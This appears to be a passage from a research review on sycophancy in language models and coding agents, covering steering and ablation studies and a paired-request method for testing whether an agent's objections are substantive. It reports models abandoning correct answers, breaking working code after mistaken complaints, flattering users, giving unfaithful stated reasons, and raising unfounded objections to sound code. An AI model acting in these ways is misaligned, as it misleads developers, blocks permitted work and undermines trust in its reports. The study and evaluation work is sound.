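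| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 16.9% → 19.7% | 27.3% → 33.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 points |

Short replies could have up to 96 tokens (256 for OLMo 2), and full replies up to 1,024. The higher limit mostly increased corrections. When Qwen3-4B could reason for longer, it abandoned more right answers on MMLU, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.65. A test that counted only abandoned right answers would have made the model look worse.

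Lee also works out when complaints improve accuracy overall. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

which is positive when *a* < *c*/(*c* + *k*). For the coding agent that fixed 7 of 10 faults and broke 4 of 40 working pieces, the break-even point is 0.7 / 0.8 = 87.5%. Since 80% of its work was right, responding to complaints helped. If 95% had been right, the same agent would have done more harm than good, even though its balanced accuracy would still have been 0.8.

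Lee trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to predict which wrong answers they would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers they would abandon, beyond what their confidence already indicated, so yielding and self-correction looked like one tendency to switch answers. With full replies, it no longer improved on predictions from confidence, so the two behaviours seem to be distinct once a model can finish its reasoning. Even with full replies, though, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had been at least 90% sure of.

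This is consistent with Bui's results and may help explain some of them. Lee's study involved no code. Bui ran the patch reviews at low reasoning effort, which may be one reason a bare complaint affected correct and incorrect work alike. But more reasoning probably wouldn't fully fix the problem. In SWE-Together coding sessions at high effort, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash still made edits after about two thirds of mistaken complaints. Multiple-choice questions also make self-correction easier, because a model that drops a wrong answer has only three options left.

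The two studies' results conflict more directly on whether instructions help. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect in Lee's test, while a similar instruction greatly reduced false reversals by the Gemini models. The Qwen model is much smaller and could write only 96 tokens, so the difference may reflect a limited ability to follow the instruction.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested ways to reduce how often models give way without good reason, some applied in training and some while the model was running. These methods often made models less willing to accept real evidence too, even when the researchers optimised for both resisting unsupported challenges and accepting evidence. Room to reason may help a model distinguish good complaints from bad ones, but the model may still lose that ability when developers train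 it to resist.

### Other companies and real users

Bui works at Google and tested only Gemini models. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison, with nine models from several companies. While an agent was fixing a bug, a simulated user made a small, plausible but wrong edit to the relevant code and sent a message about it. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end.

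Other models therefore yield to mistaken users too, not just Gemini, though the strongest models resisted well. But Tan and colleagues measured only one side of balanced accuracy, because they didn't include helpful edits by the user. An agent that overwrote everything the user touched could have scored just as well as one that checked each edit.

Real complaints also contain more than the simulated ones. *SWE-chat* sorts them into reports that something is broken, rejections of the work, and corrections in which the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information. Bui acknowledges that real users often mix valid and mistaken points in one message, while the simulated users' mistaken complaints were usually brief objections with no failing case. A developer at the online shop might write that the price cache is broken and that prices must now update within a minute. If the cache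 is not broken but the one-minute limit is a new requirement, the agent should change code that was correct when it wrote it.

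## What the inside of the model shows about agreement

Two agents may withdraw the same correct answer after a complaint, one because it gave the complaint too much weight as evidence and the other because it tends to please users. Their replies could be identical, but researchers with a copy of a model can also examine the numbers it computes while producing a reply, and change them to see the effect.

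### Finding a direction and pushing on it

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To look for a pattern that goes with yielding, researchers collect replies in which the model yields and replies in which it doesn't, then subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activations when the model yields − average activations when it does not

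If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for replies that yield and (1, 1) for replies that don't, the direction would be (2, 0), so only the first number would matter. A new reply's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a random reply that yields scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

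A high AUC shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Researchers therefore add a multiple of the direction while the model is answering, which they call steering:

new activations = activations + α × direction

A positive α should produce more yielding and a negative α less. If both happen and other behaviour stays the same, the direction has some specific influence on yielding.

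### Yielding, agreeing and praising

Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to compare agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. Their data were simple sums and eight sets of facts, such as which country a city is in. The user made a true or false claim, and the reply came with or without praise such as "You are brilliant".

The same pattern appeared in five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. So the model's activations when it agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 differ from those when it agrees that 18 − 12 = 6, although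 the two replies have the same form.

Steering three of the models gave the following changes, in percentage points, averaged over all layers. The largest change in either of the other two behaviours is in brackets.

| Model | Agreeing with false claims | Agreeing with true claims | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
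| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

A developer who trains an agent to stop flattering people may therefore get one that sounds stricter but still accepts the same wrong diagnoses. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the unsteered models rarely yielded or flattered on such easy questions, and the researchers mostly increased those behaviours instead of removing them.

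Steering had much less effect on harder questions about popular misconceptions. Qwen3-30B originally agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time, and strong steering against yielding reduced this only to 45.3%. Its agreement with true claims barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.0%. *Beacon* (2025) found that steering reduced openly emotional agreement, but subtler, hedged agreement that avoided conflict remained.

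Models may represent yielding on facts differently from yielding on opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving way on facts with dropping a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. The internal directions for the two behaviours were similar in Gemma 3 12B (0.84) but nearly unrelated in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11). A classifier trained on Llama's factual yielding had an AUC of 0.91 on facts but 0.61 on opinions. The cause of a bug is a matter of fact, while a choice between two workable designs is closer to opinion. In some models, greater firmness about bugs might therefore leave the model just as easy to sway on architecture.

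#### A direction that disappeared

These methods can also find directions that don't exist. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for signs that a model was about to abandon a right answer. Their first attempt, on 52 replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave an AUC of 0.81. But each reply was represented by 1,536 numbers, and with so few replies, some direction will separate almost any two groups. On questions left out when building the direction, the AUC was 0.53. With more data it rose to 0.58, and in Llama 3.2 1B it was 0.55. The same procedure perfectly detected whether the user had complained, so it can find a direction when one exists.

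Aamir and Bin Adil's findings don't contradict those of Vennemeyer, Baez and their colleagues, who read the activations at the end of the reply, when the model had already yielded or held firm. Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the reply began, and predicting that a model will yield is harder than recognising that it has.

### Tracing an opinion through the model

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the point at which a user's opinion changes the answer. They tested three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on science questions that each model answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

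They ran each question with and without the opinion, copied part of the activity from the run without it into the run with it, and checked whether the right answer returned. They measured the recovery from the right answer's lead over the suggested one:

recovery = (lead after copying − lead with opinion) / (lead without opinion − lead with opinion)

A recovery of 0 means the copied part made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the original lead. For comparison, the researchers swapped the letters of two answers without adding an opinion, to give the model a legitimate reason to choose a different letter.

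In Llama 3.1 8B, the letter-swap test showed that the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards, but the opinion already had an effect at around layer 12. The opinion therefore seems to influence which answer the model retrieves, rather than overrule one it has already chosen.

A few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, accounted for most of this effect. The researchers kept only questions on which the model yielded, and replacing the output of four heads cut yielding from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models, the effect was spread across more heads.

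Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, or suggested it only after the model had answered. When the user just asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same, and some of the others appeared to suppress the original right answer. A developer's messages "I think the bug is in the parser" and "that's wrong, redo it" may therefore affect an agent through partly different mechanisms, so making the agent resist one might not help it resist the other.

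The opinion heads also existed before post-training, as seven of the ten strongest were already among the top ten in the base model. But post-training can strengthen yielding. The average effect of the ten heads more than doubled afterwards, from 0.051 to 0.116, while the heads that retrieve answers hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. If the same heads also carry right ones, disabling them would make a model ignore useful corrections.

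### Yielding as the use of evidence

Shapira and colleagues argue that this is a general risk. A model has to revise its answers when the conversation supplies new information, and a user's belief is information, though weak evidence. On this view, revising answers is useful, but a model that yields to a false claim gives an unsupported statement too much weight, and it need not be seeking approval when it does so.

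In an initial test of four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, wrong answers attributed to experts, textbooks and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than wrong answers attributed to users. When a user and a more credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the more credible source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

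The models yielded about equally whether the prompt said that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This is good evidence that they weren't deliberately trying to please the user, but it can't rule out a habit of agreeing, learned in training, that operates whether or not the user is watching. Models also followed users more often than unnamed third parties with equally little support, so users may get some extra deference.

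Earlier work fits the argument less well. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models yielded to a user's opinion regardless of how much expertise the user claimed. A model that weighed evidence sensibly should give an expert's opinion more weight. Models may treat a user's claim to expertise differently from a report of what a professor or textbook says.

#### Removing a thousand weights

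To find out whether yielding and useful updating share machinery, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights that support yielding in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. For each one, they estimated how much removing it would increase the loss on yielding replies, which makes those replies less likely:

predicted change in loss = −weight × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

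They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the model's other weights to zero, out of billions. Llama then yielded 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, when the wording was like that used to choose the weights. Performance on most general tests stayed close to the original. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect.

But the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources, even though no such corrections were used in choosing the weights. The table shows how much each claim changed the log-odds of the answer it suggested.

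| Model | Claim | Original | After removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | User suggests a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | User suggests a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reliable source gives the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, the intervention weakened the useful response more than the harmful one. The reliable sources included a tool that returned an answer, so a coding agent altered in this way might pay less attention to a failing test as well as to a mistaken user, though nobody has tested this.

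Agreement with users and agreement with reliable sources depend on only some of the same weights. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using reliable sources instead of users, 30% matched the original selection in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Repeating the original selection with new examples produced overlaps of 70% and 85%, while selecting weights for plain factual recall produced an overlap of about 1%. A remedy that targets agreement with users more selectively may therefore be possible.

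Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or validation of their personal views. This is further evidence, from a different method, that yielding and flattery are separate.

Comparing whole models also showed a trade-off between resisting users' suggestions and accepting those from credible sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion would have corrected it.

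### Is the stated reason the real one?

An agent might object to keeping a copy of the prices on each server, saying that customers would see different prices. That reason may be true even if something else caused the objection, such as the word "quick" in the request. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the causes of the model's output. A faithful explanation need not mention every internal step, and the reasoning it describes can be bad. But written reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful.

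*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), however, found that changing an agent's reasoning text strongly affected what it did next, while steering its activations did not. The researchers could read from the activations how decisively the agent favoured one action. But pushing the activations along a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced it in 20.8%.

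This evidence concerns reasoning that the agent writes before it acts. A reason in the final reply may come after the decision, too late to have caused it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests earlier steps by altering the activity behind a step so that it should lead to one particular new answer, then checking whether the model gives that answer. This is a stricter test than checking whether performance gets worse, since almost any disturbance can do that. A similar test of the price objection would change the model's internal record of three servers to one and check whether the objection disappeared.

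None of these studies tests an agent's objection to a plan in this way. Developers can check an agent's stated reason against the code, but until someone runs such a test, they should treat it as weak evidence of why the agent objected.

### Inside coding agents

Most of this work uses open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and questions with one right answer. Outside researchers can't repeat it on Claude or GPT models because they don't have access to the weights.

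*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) is the closest study of coding agents, based on 22,714 recorded runs by two open models on real repositories. Simple classifiers could detect from the models' activations whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83. They could also predict the results of edits about 25 steps ahead, though only weakly at that distance, with AUCs of roughly 0.55 and 0.65 on the two benchmarks.

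The classifiers' AUC of 0.83 may overstate their advantage over the models that reviewed finished code in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, which were 53% accurate. Those reviewers judged right and wrong code written for the same request, while the classifiers could also benefit from some tasks being easier than others. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt will pass. The agents may therefore carry information about whether their code works, which a substantive objection would need, but Silva and colleagues didn't test whether the agents use it.

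Steering can change how coding agents work. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) tested a method designed to reduce overthinking and excessive action, which improved benchmark results by 2% to 7%. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) is closer to pushback because its method detects impossible instructions and steers a screen-operating agent towards stopping. However, results from chat may not carry over to agents. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) found that steering against refusals had up to twice the effect in some models when they ran as agents, and a weaker effect in others.

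None of these studies examines an agent that disputes a design. To look for a direction behind substantive objections, researchers would have to compare objections to flawed plans with objections to sound ones. Comparing only objections with compliant replies would give them a direction for objecting in general, whether or not the plan was flawed.

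## How to test whether an objection is substantive

A team can find out what an agent's objections depend on, without access to the model's weights, by giving the agent flawed and sound versions of the same request and comparing the replies. The team should use its own code for this test, because results from public projects may not apply to it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested code-review agents on 1,800 changes, each containing a known bug. The best agent found 71.9% of the bugs in public projects within its first five comments. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project.

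### Building the pairs

The trial needs about 50 pairs of requests that are identical except for one flaw, planted in either the request or the code. Suppose the online shop's developer writes, "Keep a copy of the product prices in each server's memory." In the sound version, the repository has code that makes every server discard its copy when a price changes. In the flawed version, that code is missing, so customers would see old prices. The request is the same in both versions, so the agent can tell them apart only by reading the code.

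Past bugs, reverted changes and rejected designs are good sources of flaws. *WitnessGym* (Qi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) plants new bugs in code that an existing test runs, keeps each bug only if the test then fails, and removes the test before the agent sees the project. Few tests catch a bad design, so two engineers should independently confirm that one version of the design is sound and the other isn't. The team should drop any pair on which the engineers disagree.

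The flaw should be the only clue to whether the agent has been given a sound version or a flawed one. Fixes often add code, so sound versions may tend to be longer unless the team creates some of the flaws by adding code. The project's history shouldn't reveal which version is flawed, and the request should read like ordinary work. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, some agents recognised that they were in a test when the simulated user sent only a bare instruction to refactor.

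### Running and judging the trial

Each version should run in a fresh session with the team's usual harness and instruction files. In a shared session, the agent could compare the two versions, and the earlier conversation could also make it more sycophantic (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025). The team should also run some requests twice, unchanged, to see how much the agent's answers vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test.

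Someone who won't be judging reduces each of the agent's replies to its claims and reasons, leaving out praise, apologies and expressions of confidence. Two engineers independently check each reason against the code. They record whether the agent disputed the merits of the request and whether its reasons were right. They record policy refusals and requests for missing information separately.

The engineers need to check the reasons because a model can reach the right verdict through wrong reasoning. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge code with known security flaws and the same code after the fix. Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% rested on wrong reasoning. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the faulty one as good practice, so a developer who followed its advice would have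 left the flaw in place.

The team should report the share of objections with the right reason separately from discrimination. If the team discarded badly reasoned objections to flawed requests but counted every objection to sound ones, an agent that objected at random would score below zero on discrimination. The engineers may also find a real flaw that nobody planted. It will usually be in both versions, which leaves the pair without a sound one, so the team should fix the flaw and run the pair again.

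### Calculating the result

Suppose the agent objects to 35 of the 50 flawed requests and 15 of the 50 sound ones. Its discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. If the 100 runs are independent, the margin of error at the 95% level is roughly

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.18

so the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58. The agent's objections almost certainly depend on the flaw to some extent, but it could be a fairly weak reviewer or a good one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that this kind of formula is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items. Here the error is small, as an interval based on Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, runs from 0.21 to 0.55.

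The two runs in a pair aren't really independent, because they share almost all their code. The results might look like this:

| | Objected to the sound version | Did not object to the sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the flawed version | 13 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Did not object to the flawed version | 2 pairs | 13 pairs |

Only the 24 pairs with different answers affect discrimination, which is still (22 − 2) / 50 = 0.40. The margin becomes 1.96 × √(22 + 2 − 20²/50) / 50 ≈ 0.16, so the interval is 0.24 to 0.56.

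Running every request three times gives 300 replies but only 50 pairs. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, the correct standard error can be more than three times the one people usually report. The simplest remedy is to average the repeated answers for each pair before calculating the confidence interval. Even then, 50 pairs are too few to rank similar agents. If two agents each have a margin of error of 0.18, the difference between them has a margin of about 0.25.

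The table of pairs also shows how often the agent gave both versions the same answer. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran a similar test on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged both versions in 53% of pairs and neither in 27%. It flagged only the vulnerable version in 17.7% and only the fixed one in 1.9%, and the difference between these two rates gives a discrimination of about 0.16. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and its discrimination was 0.09. Yet it had the highest F1 score of the seven main models, because flagging nearly everything raises F1, a common measure of detection.

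### When flaws are rare

Half of the requests in the trial are flawed, probably far more than in ordinary work. If the agent still objects to 70% of flawed requests and 30% of sound ones, a smaller share of its objections will be right when flaws are rarer.

| Flawed requests per 100 | Right objections | Wrong objections | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 20 | 14 | 24 | 37% |
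| 10 | 7 | 27 | 21% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 28.5 | 11% |

Wrong objections take time to check. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that people needed about 10 minutes to check a warning from a bug-finding tool, or about 3 minutes with a model's explanation. If an agent's objections took 10 minutes each and one request in ten were flawed, the developer would spend 340 minutes checking 34 objections to find seven flaws, or about 49 minutes per flaw. At 3 minutes each, it would be about 15 minutes per flaw. That is little time to spend on a flaw that would have shown customers the wrong prices, but a lot for one that would only have made the code untidy.

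Wrong objections can mislead developers as well as waste their time. *ConceptRM* (2026) points out that junior developers may accept a confident but mistaken review comment, while senior developers spend effort disproving it. In a 15-day trial described in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine experienced developers agreed that a review tool saved them time. Two said its reviews were factually wrong, and three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas.

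### Swap the designs

An agent's ability to tell flawed instructions from sound ones doesn't fully explain why it objects, so the team should follow up some of the objections. Suppose the developer proposed keeping a copy of the prices on each server, and the agent recommended one shared cache instead. To follow up, the developer proposes the shared cache in a fresh session with the same code.

If the agent accepts the shared cache, its preference doesn't depend on who proposed what. If it now recommends a copy on each server, it is probably contradicting whatever the user suggests. An agent that rejects both designs may still have a good reason, for example if it recommends having no cache each time because the page doesn't need one.

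The check adapts a method from *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026). Buchan told a small Llama model opposite opinions in separate conversations. On seven of 25 topics, including whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. It had a stable preference for books over films, agreeing 90% of the time that books are better and disagreeing about as often with the opposite claim. Testing only the first claim would have made the model look just as sycophantic on this topic.

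A stable preference can still be a habit, since an agent that recommends a shared cache in every project would pass this check without considering whether the shop needs one.

### Remove the fact behind the objection

The team can test whether the agent considered this particular shop by changing the fact it gave as its reason. If the agent objected that three servers would show different prices, the team can change the project to run on one server and repeat the request in a fresh session.

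If the objection disappears, it probably depended on the number of servers. If the agent repeats it unchanged, it either didn't use that fact or found another mention of three servers that the team forgot to edit. If the agent objects for a new reason, the engineers should check whether that reason is true and whether it already applied to the original code. If the agent finds a new reason every time the team removes the last one, and those reasons are usually wrong, it has a habit of objecting.

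*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) similarly uses altered questions to test whether a model follows its stated reasoning and whether that reasoning is complete.

The team should also try a change that is irrelevant to the objection, such as renaming variables. Lu and colleagues made such edits to small test programs, leaving the security flaws intact. With a basic prompt, the ten models' average score for correct reasoning fell from about 53% to 27%. If the agent drops its objection as often when a variable is renamed as when two servers are removed, the number of servers wasn't the reason for the objection.

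### Change the wording and keep the plan

A team can test whether an agent's objections depend on how a request is framed by presenting the same plan tentatively ("Would it make sense to keep a copy on each server?"), firmly ("We've decided to keep a copy on each server") and as a colleague's idea. It can also run the trial with and without any line in the system prompt that invites criticism. If the agent objects to the same requests each time, its objections don't depend on these cues. If these cues change its answers, the team needs to check whether the changes occur on flawed requests, sound ones or both.

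In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable functions and their fixed versions, and changed only the text around the code. The table shows the percentage-point increase in how often two of the models flagged the vulnerable code and the fixed code.

| Change in the prompt | Model | Vulnerable code | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses the harm of missing a flaw, not the benefit of clearing safe code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +13.6 | +18.7 |
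| Same change | GPT-5.2 | +21.5 | +21.7 |
| Says an earlier analysis found the code vulnerable, not safe | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
| Same change | GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Names a junior developer as the author, not a senior security engineer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Same change | GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 |

The two columns rise and fall together, so the wording changed how readily the models objected but did not help them distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. A developer who tested only flawed code would have concluded that stressing the harm made both models better reviewers.

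Totals can also hide changes that offset each other. Claude's −0.7 looks like no effect, but the model flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was junior and 15 others only when the author was senior. Some of these 27 changes may be random, so the team should compare such a count with the number of answers that change when it runs the same prompt twice.

The tone of a request may affect an agent's code as well as its reply. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* that five open-weight models wrote less correct and less secure code when requests were urgent or pressuring. If an agent stops objecting under pressure, the team should check its code with particular care.

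### Compare the reply with the edits and tests

For each objection, an engineer should read the changed files alongside the reply. If the agent warns that prices will differ between servers and then builds the copies anyway, the warning may still be substantive, but the agent has to say in its reply that it built them. The engineer should also read the edits when the agent raised no objection, since it may have built a shared cache without mentioning it.

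The team should run tests that the agent didn't write. An agent's own tests can miss its mistakes, and Cuadron and Gupta found that a follow-up request is about twice as likely to fail when it builds on such a mistake.

When an agent says that existing code is wrong and rewrites it, the team can run the old and new versions on the same tests, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* did.

| Original code | Agent's version | What the result suggests |
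|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The objection was right |
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The rewrite was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | The agent broke working code |
| Fails | Fails | The fix didn't work, or the tests demand something the task doesn't |

Overturning objections that failed this comparison cut the five models' average rate of wrongful rejections from 69.0% to 28.9% on one set of short programming tasks. The share of buggy programs they accepted rose by at most 0.4 percentage points. The method works less well when the tests cover few cases. For example, a test suite that never changes a price would pass the shop's code even if the servers showed old prices.

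### When there is no single right answer

Good engineers would sometimes disagree about a plan. Caching prices on each server is fast and keeps working if the shared cache goes down, while a shared cache keeps prices consistent. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, so the team can't count an objection to either one as right or wrong.

Useful advice here describes a real trade-off and leaves the choice to the developer. For example, the agent might say that separate copies would save a network call on each page but could show old prices for up to a minute after a promotion starts. The engineers can check both claims against the code, then judge whether the agent mentioned the drawbacks that matter to the shop. They should list those drawbacks before reading the reply, so that good writing doesn't sway them. They should mark the agent down for calling a workable design broken, but not for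 preferring a design they would have rejected.

Matched pairs can still help, because engineers who can't agree on the better design may agree on what would favour each one. The team could write one version of the task in which prices change twice a year and another in which they change every few minutes, which makes the case for a shared cache much stronger. An agent that recommends the cache equally strongly in both isn't weighing the trade-off, even if some of the engineers would make the same choice.

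The agent also needs the relevant facts. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three researchers examined 100 false alarms from an automated reviewer and attributed 13 to missing knowledge, such as a project's conventions. If the shop has promised its suppliers that prices will update within a minute, that promise should be in the repository or the request before anyone judges the agent's advice.

### Questions to ask about a single objection

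A developer facing one objection can't calculate a rate, but can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. "Are you sure?" is a poor question because the agent may simply give way. It is better to ask for one of three things:

- **A failing case.** "Write a test that changes a price and shows two servers returning different ones." The developer should run the test and check that it fails for the reason the agent gave.
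- **A file and line.** "Where does the code assume that there is only one copy?" This helps with vague criticism. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, 48.2% of the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an example that anyone could check.
- **A measurement.** "How long does it take to fetch the prices, and how long does the whole page take?" This suits objections about speed, memory or cost.

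A failing case is the strongest evidence for an objection, but an agent that can't produce one may still be right. Qi and colleagues told agents the type and location of planted bugs, and the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, demonstrated only 68.9% of them. Suppose an agent has that success rate and never produces a convincing failing case for a bug that doesn't exist. If 70% of its objections are right, an objection it can't demonstrate still has about a 42% chance of being right. If only 21% are right, as in the example where one request in ten is flawed, the chance falls to about 7%.

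Some design objections have no failing case yet, because the problem will appear only when the shop grows. The developer can ask the agent what would make it withdraw the objection. If the agent says it would do so if prices changed less than once a day, the developer can check how often they change.
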